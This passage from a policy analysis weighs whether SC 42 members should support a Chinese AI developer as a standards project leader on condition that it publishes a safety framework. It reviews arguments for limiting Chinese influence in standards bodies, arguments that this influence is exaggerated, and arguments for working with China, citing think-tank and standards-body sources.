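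None of the three countries can be sure that the startup follows its framework. It could copy most of the text from a competitor without changing how its release team works. The countries could reduce this risk by also asking for an account of one real release decision, including the test results and who approved the release. A company could falsify the account too, but it would have to lie about specific events, and a former employee or an outside tester might notice.

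If the startup refuses to publish, SAC can still go ahead. The project would start if it drew fewer than 14 votes against and enough experts from other countries, and the committee might well accept SAC's nominee. The startup would then get the role without changing anything, and other developers would learn that they could ignore the request.

If the ballot failed, or the committee preferred another leader, SAC could nominate someone from Alibaba or CESI. SAC would lose some time but could still get its project, so it would have little reason to press the startup to publish. The startup would lose the chance to lead the drafting, though its engineer could join the working group as an ordinary expert and argue for the same tests.

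China could apply the same condition to other countries' candidates. If an American developer without a published framework put forward a project leader, SAC could vote against that person. Britain, Canada and Singapore would have to vote the same way, or their condition would look like a pretext for blocking Chinese candidates.

The condition would be hardest to enforce once the startup had the role. It could publish a framework in time for the ballot and drop it a year later. The committee can approve a change of project leader, but many members would hesitate to disrupt a half-finished draft over something the startup had done outside SC 42.

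## What would more Chinese influence cost or gain the other members?

A country that offers to support a Chinese project leader in return for a safety framework has to accept a Chinese engineer being in charge of a text for about three years. Many American officials and analysts would object to this, because they want to limit China's influence over standards. Several specialists who have studied the committees think Washington exaggerates the danger. European standards officials meet their Chinese counterparts regularly and want to work with them more.

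### The case for limiting China's influence

The United States has an official policy of countering China in international bodies. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration said it would use its position in standards bodies to promote approaches that reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence", according to ANSI's *White House Releases New AI Action Plan* (2025). The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines*, a commentary on the American and Chinese plans, welcomed the aim of countering China.

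In *If the U.S. Doesn't Set Global Tech Standards, China Will*, Tews and Hogg (2025) describe critics' fears about Chinese influence. Their main example is New IP, a redesign of the internet that Chinese engineers presented at an ITU forum in 2019. They say it would have attached people's identities to every website they visited. They also accuse Chinese officials of flooding meetings with proposals and voting as a bloc. They argue that Chinese work on facial recognition in UN bodies makes real-time tracking of whole populations look legitimate.

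With AI, critics also worry about political content. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) points to a safety benchmark from CAICT, the institute behind the Chinese commitments. The benchmark's "content safety" category covers how models handle territorial sovereignty, historical issues and major national policies. If other countries copied Chinese rules, Chinese models would already comply. An American developer would have to build a separate version for each of these markets, stay out of them, or suppress answers that Beijing dislikes.

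Basu makes the human rights argument in *China's Pivot on Global AI* (2026), part of a Carnegie series by academics and activists. Basu thinks that Beijing uses AI governance to entrench state control and that it wants the standards governing AI elsewhere to reflect its own rules. The standards bodies accept that their work touches on rights. In December 2025, ISO, IEC and ITU jointly promised to study the relationship between standards and human rights, according to ANSI's *International Standards Organizations Issue Seoul Statement on AI Standards* (2025).

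Most of these critics want more Americans to take part in standards bodies and don't propose to expel China. Tews and Hogg would pay for American engineers to attend, form coalitions with allies and promote IEEE, where they think transparency reduces Chinese influence. Encode, an AI policy group, wants more money for NIST, the US standards agency. A congressional commission on China advised the government to lead international standards on autonomous systems such as humanoid robots (ANSI, *U.S.-China Economic Security Review Commission Releases 2025 Report to Congress*, 2025). In October 2026, two of its commissioners discussed how Congress could strengthen American participation and leadership in international institutions, according to the commission's website (USCC).

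Someone who holds this view can tolerate a Chinese expert in a working group but would find it very hard to support a Chinese convenor. The post would reward the developer, but it is also one these critics want Americans to win.

American policy has been less consistent than the Action Plan suggests. Wong and Fedasiuk complain that the administration has treated multilateral standards bodies as an obstacle to innovation instead of competing in them. According to Tech Policy Press' *The US Aims to Win the AI Race*, the administration seems more annoyed by "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct than by Chinese influence. If so, it might dislike a demanding safety standard no matter who proposed it. But the American vote in SC 42 belongs to ANSI, a private organisation whose members include many companies with their own reasons to want common standards.

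### The case that Washington exaggerates

Sheehan and Feldgoise (2023) say in *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards* that Chinese participation is growing and that the Chinese Communist Party isn't trustworthy, but they argue that standards bodies' procedures make manipulation difficult. A country with a bad proposal first has to get it past experts from other countries, which is slow and cumbersome in ISO, and then persuade companies to use the resulting standard. Companies can usually ignore a voluntary standard they dislike, as many have done with standards from ITU-T.

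Sheehan and Feldgoise cite 15 responses from American private-sector organisations, mostly industry associations, to a NIST inquiry about Chinese participation. One response described a case of undue influence, and two others asserted that the problem existed. Standards professionals also told them in private that manipulation was the exception. In 2021, The Wall Street Journal had reported one such exception, in which Chinese participants at two telecoms meetings received instructions to vote for Huawei's proposal.

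Fifteen responses is a small sample, and some organisations may have kept quiet because they feared a backlash in China or an overreaction in Washington. Sheehan and Feldgoise raise this possibility and call their conclusion tentative.

Other specialists object to the statistics that alarmed Washington. *Unpacking the Biden Administration’s Strategy for Technical Standards* (2023), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that security officials misused NIST data by equating a growing number of Chinese submissions with growing influence, and that participants' technical skill is a better guide. ITIF's earlier *America’s National Security Concerns Over China Shouldn’t Imperil Its Leadership* (2023) makes a similar complaint about counts of committee posts. CSET's *Will China Set Global Tech Standards?* calls the coordinated Chinese effort on 5G an exception, because Chinese companies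 had a technical advantage there. The figures also vary by standards body. Tews and Hogg report that China held over 30 per cent of leadership positions in ITU's technical committees in 2021, but ITU is where Chinese members are strongest. In ISO that year, according to Sheehan and Feldgoise, China ranked sixth for committee secretariats and held slightly fewer than in 2016.

Most of this research predates SC 42's work on the risks of generative AI. The argument that companies can ignore a bad standard is also weaker when a law refers to that standard, as the EU's AI Act does. Sheehan and Feldgoise also warn that the Chinese government could push a domestic standard through ITU-T and then require foreign companies in China to follow it as an "international" one, which would protect local firms while appearing to respect trade rules.

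### The case for working with China

In a newsletter for Chinese readers, ANSI's head, Laurie Locascio, said that without cooperation, different parts of the world might end up with incompatible standards, which would raise costs, require more testing and slow the spread of new technology (ANSI, 2026). ITIF sees a further benefit in having Chinese companies on the committees, since it encourages them to use international standards instead of specifically Chinese ones.

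European officials are putting this into practice. In July 2026 Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the European standards bodies' joint AI committee, spoke at a forum in Shanghai hosted by CESI, the institute that runs China's mirror committee. According to an account CEN-CENELEC published in August, the visit allowed exchanges with CESI and the mirror committee on each side's regulations, on how European and Chinese approaches might complement each other, and on possible cooperation in governance, testing and standardisation methods. The account mentions no formal agreement, joint project or timetable.

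SESEC's *International Forum on AI Standardization Convened at WAIC 2026 in Shanghai* reports that participants in a round table agreed on the general aims of training more young standards experts, developing domestic and international standards at the same time, and exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's test results. The participants came from BSI, the Russian Academy of Sciences, CESI and other organisations, so the agreement wasn't a European commitment.

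The forum produced more concrete results outside the official talks. CESI launched guidelines on AI in industrial robots with BSI, the Russian academy and industry partners. Microsoft's Chinese business and the German testing company TÜV SÜD joined CESI in a programme on trustworthy AI. The UK Foreign Office sent a representative, and delegates also came from the United States. That is a fair range of people for a Chinese event, though neither European account mentions dangerous model abilities.

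Recognizing other laboratories' test results could be the most useful of these ideas for safety. If a European laboratory accepted a Chinese laboratory's results, a developer could show foreign governments how its model performed without repeating every test. The laboratories would first have to agree on what to test and let each other check the work. The participants in Shanghai agreed only to explore the idea.

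The European Commission's standards strategy of February 2022 reflected an effort to push back against China's growing involvement, according to ChinaFile's *Will China Set Global Tech Standards?* (2022). CEN-CENELEC reported that Hallensleben, on a visit to Shanghai in July 2025, stressed the importance of EU-specific standards that still align with international ones. Europe need not worry much about a Chinese-led text in SC 42 because it can write its own if it doesn't like the result.

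### Does influence change what a standard contains?

Sheehan and Feldgoise agree with the critics that whoever supplies an early draft often has an outsized effect on the final text. That applies to American project leaders as much as to Chinese ones.

There is less evidence that Chinese participants get political content into international standards. Wong and Fedasiuk's clearest examples are Chinese domestic documents, such as CAICT's benchmark. New IP did try to change the internet internationally, but China shelved it after Western opposition. In SC 42, Alibaba leads the text on generative AI risk, but China still needs a separate version, which suggests that Chinese content rules didn't get into the international one.

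A post in ITU-T gives a Chinese developer a better chance of changing a text against the other members' wishes than an equivalent post in SC 42, because governments have more say in ITU-T and many Western companies no longer take part. Even a shelved proposal there used up other members' time.

### Would China go elsewhere if members refused?

China already uses other forums, without first having been refused more influence in the international standards bodies. At the July forum, CESI and its partners published Chinese and English versions of their standards for connecting AI agents, with open-source code. At an earlier forum, where ISO's president spoke, CESI and more than 70 companies launched an initiative on shared agent protocols, according to SESEC. People's Daily reports that China has regular channels with AI standards committees in the EU, Russia and the ASEAN group of Southeast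 Asian countries. Basu describes a broader shift in which Beijing supplements its exports of technology and standards with work through the UN and a proposed world AI cooperation organisation.

So far these forums have added to China's work in ISO without replacing it. The 2025 action plan that ANSI summarised still relies on ISO, IEC and ITU, and China has returned after defeats, as it did with WAPI. Developing countries have also given it little reason to leave. According to Basu, they use Chinese AI products and attend Chinese seminars but have not endorsed the new institutions Beijing proposes.

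Members can therefore vote down a weak Chinese draft, or support another candidate for convenor, with little risk that China will withdraw. Excluding China altogether would be far more dangerous. According to Sheehan and Feldgoise, American and European standards experts agree that it would probably be a "death knell" for the international system.

Standards from a separate forum can be compatible with ISO's. The code in the Chinese agent standards is designed to work with existing global protocols, and CESI's model for grading companies' use of AI builds on ISO/IEC 42001. Rating systems are a more likely source of duplication. CESI and its partners released a new international version of their AI benchmarks at the Shanghai forum, covering language models, agents and robots. At the same event, Hallensleben proposed a European quality index with about 20 indicators. If neither side recognises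 the other's results, a company that sells in both markets may have to be rated under both systems.

Some duplication would help safety, because two tests can catch different faults. It becomes a problem if a developer can pick the easier test and present the result as proof of international good practice.

### Are safety standards different from commercial ones?

Sheehan and Feldgoise's most important safeguard is that industry will ignore a bad standard. This works well for a connector or a data format, because companies lose money when their products don't fit together. But a safety test can be bad because it is too easy, which gives companies good reason to adopt it. The people a dangerous model might harm have no vote in SC 42 and can't avoid the harm by switching to another developer. Members should therefore be more careful about who leads a safety standard than the general record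 of these committees suggests, wherever the candidate comes from.

Countries share more interests on some safety subjects than on commercial ones. China has proposed an international standard for securing large models while they answer users' requests. According to People's Daily, it covers prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model), poisoning of the material a model works from, and data leaks between customers who share a system. American and European cloud companies face the same threats, so a government that weakened such a standard would also leave its own companies exposed.

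The word "safety" can cover political censorship as well as work on attacks and dangerous abilities, as it does in CAICT's benchmark. A member that wanted to reward a careful Chinese developer could support a project on that work and oppose one on acceptable content. It would need to settle which topics the project covers in the proposal's scope, before the vote.

What members lose also depends on the support they give. A vote to start a project commits them to little, because they can still amend the draft or reject it later. Providing experts is a larger commitment. Sheehan and Feldgoise cite an estimate that a company may spend over $300,000 a year on one standards engineer's committee work, so a government might have to subsidise any expert it promised. A convenorship is the largest concession, because other countries lose a post that China could keep for several terms. The United States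 would probably oppose that even for a developer with an excellent safety record. Britain might at least consider voting for a well-prepared project on testing, since BSI already works with CESI.
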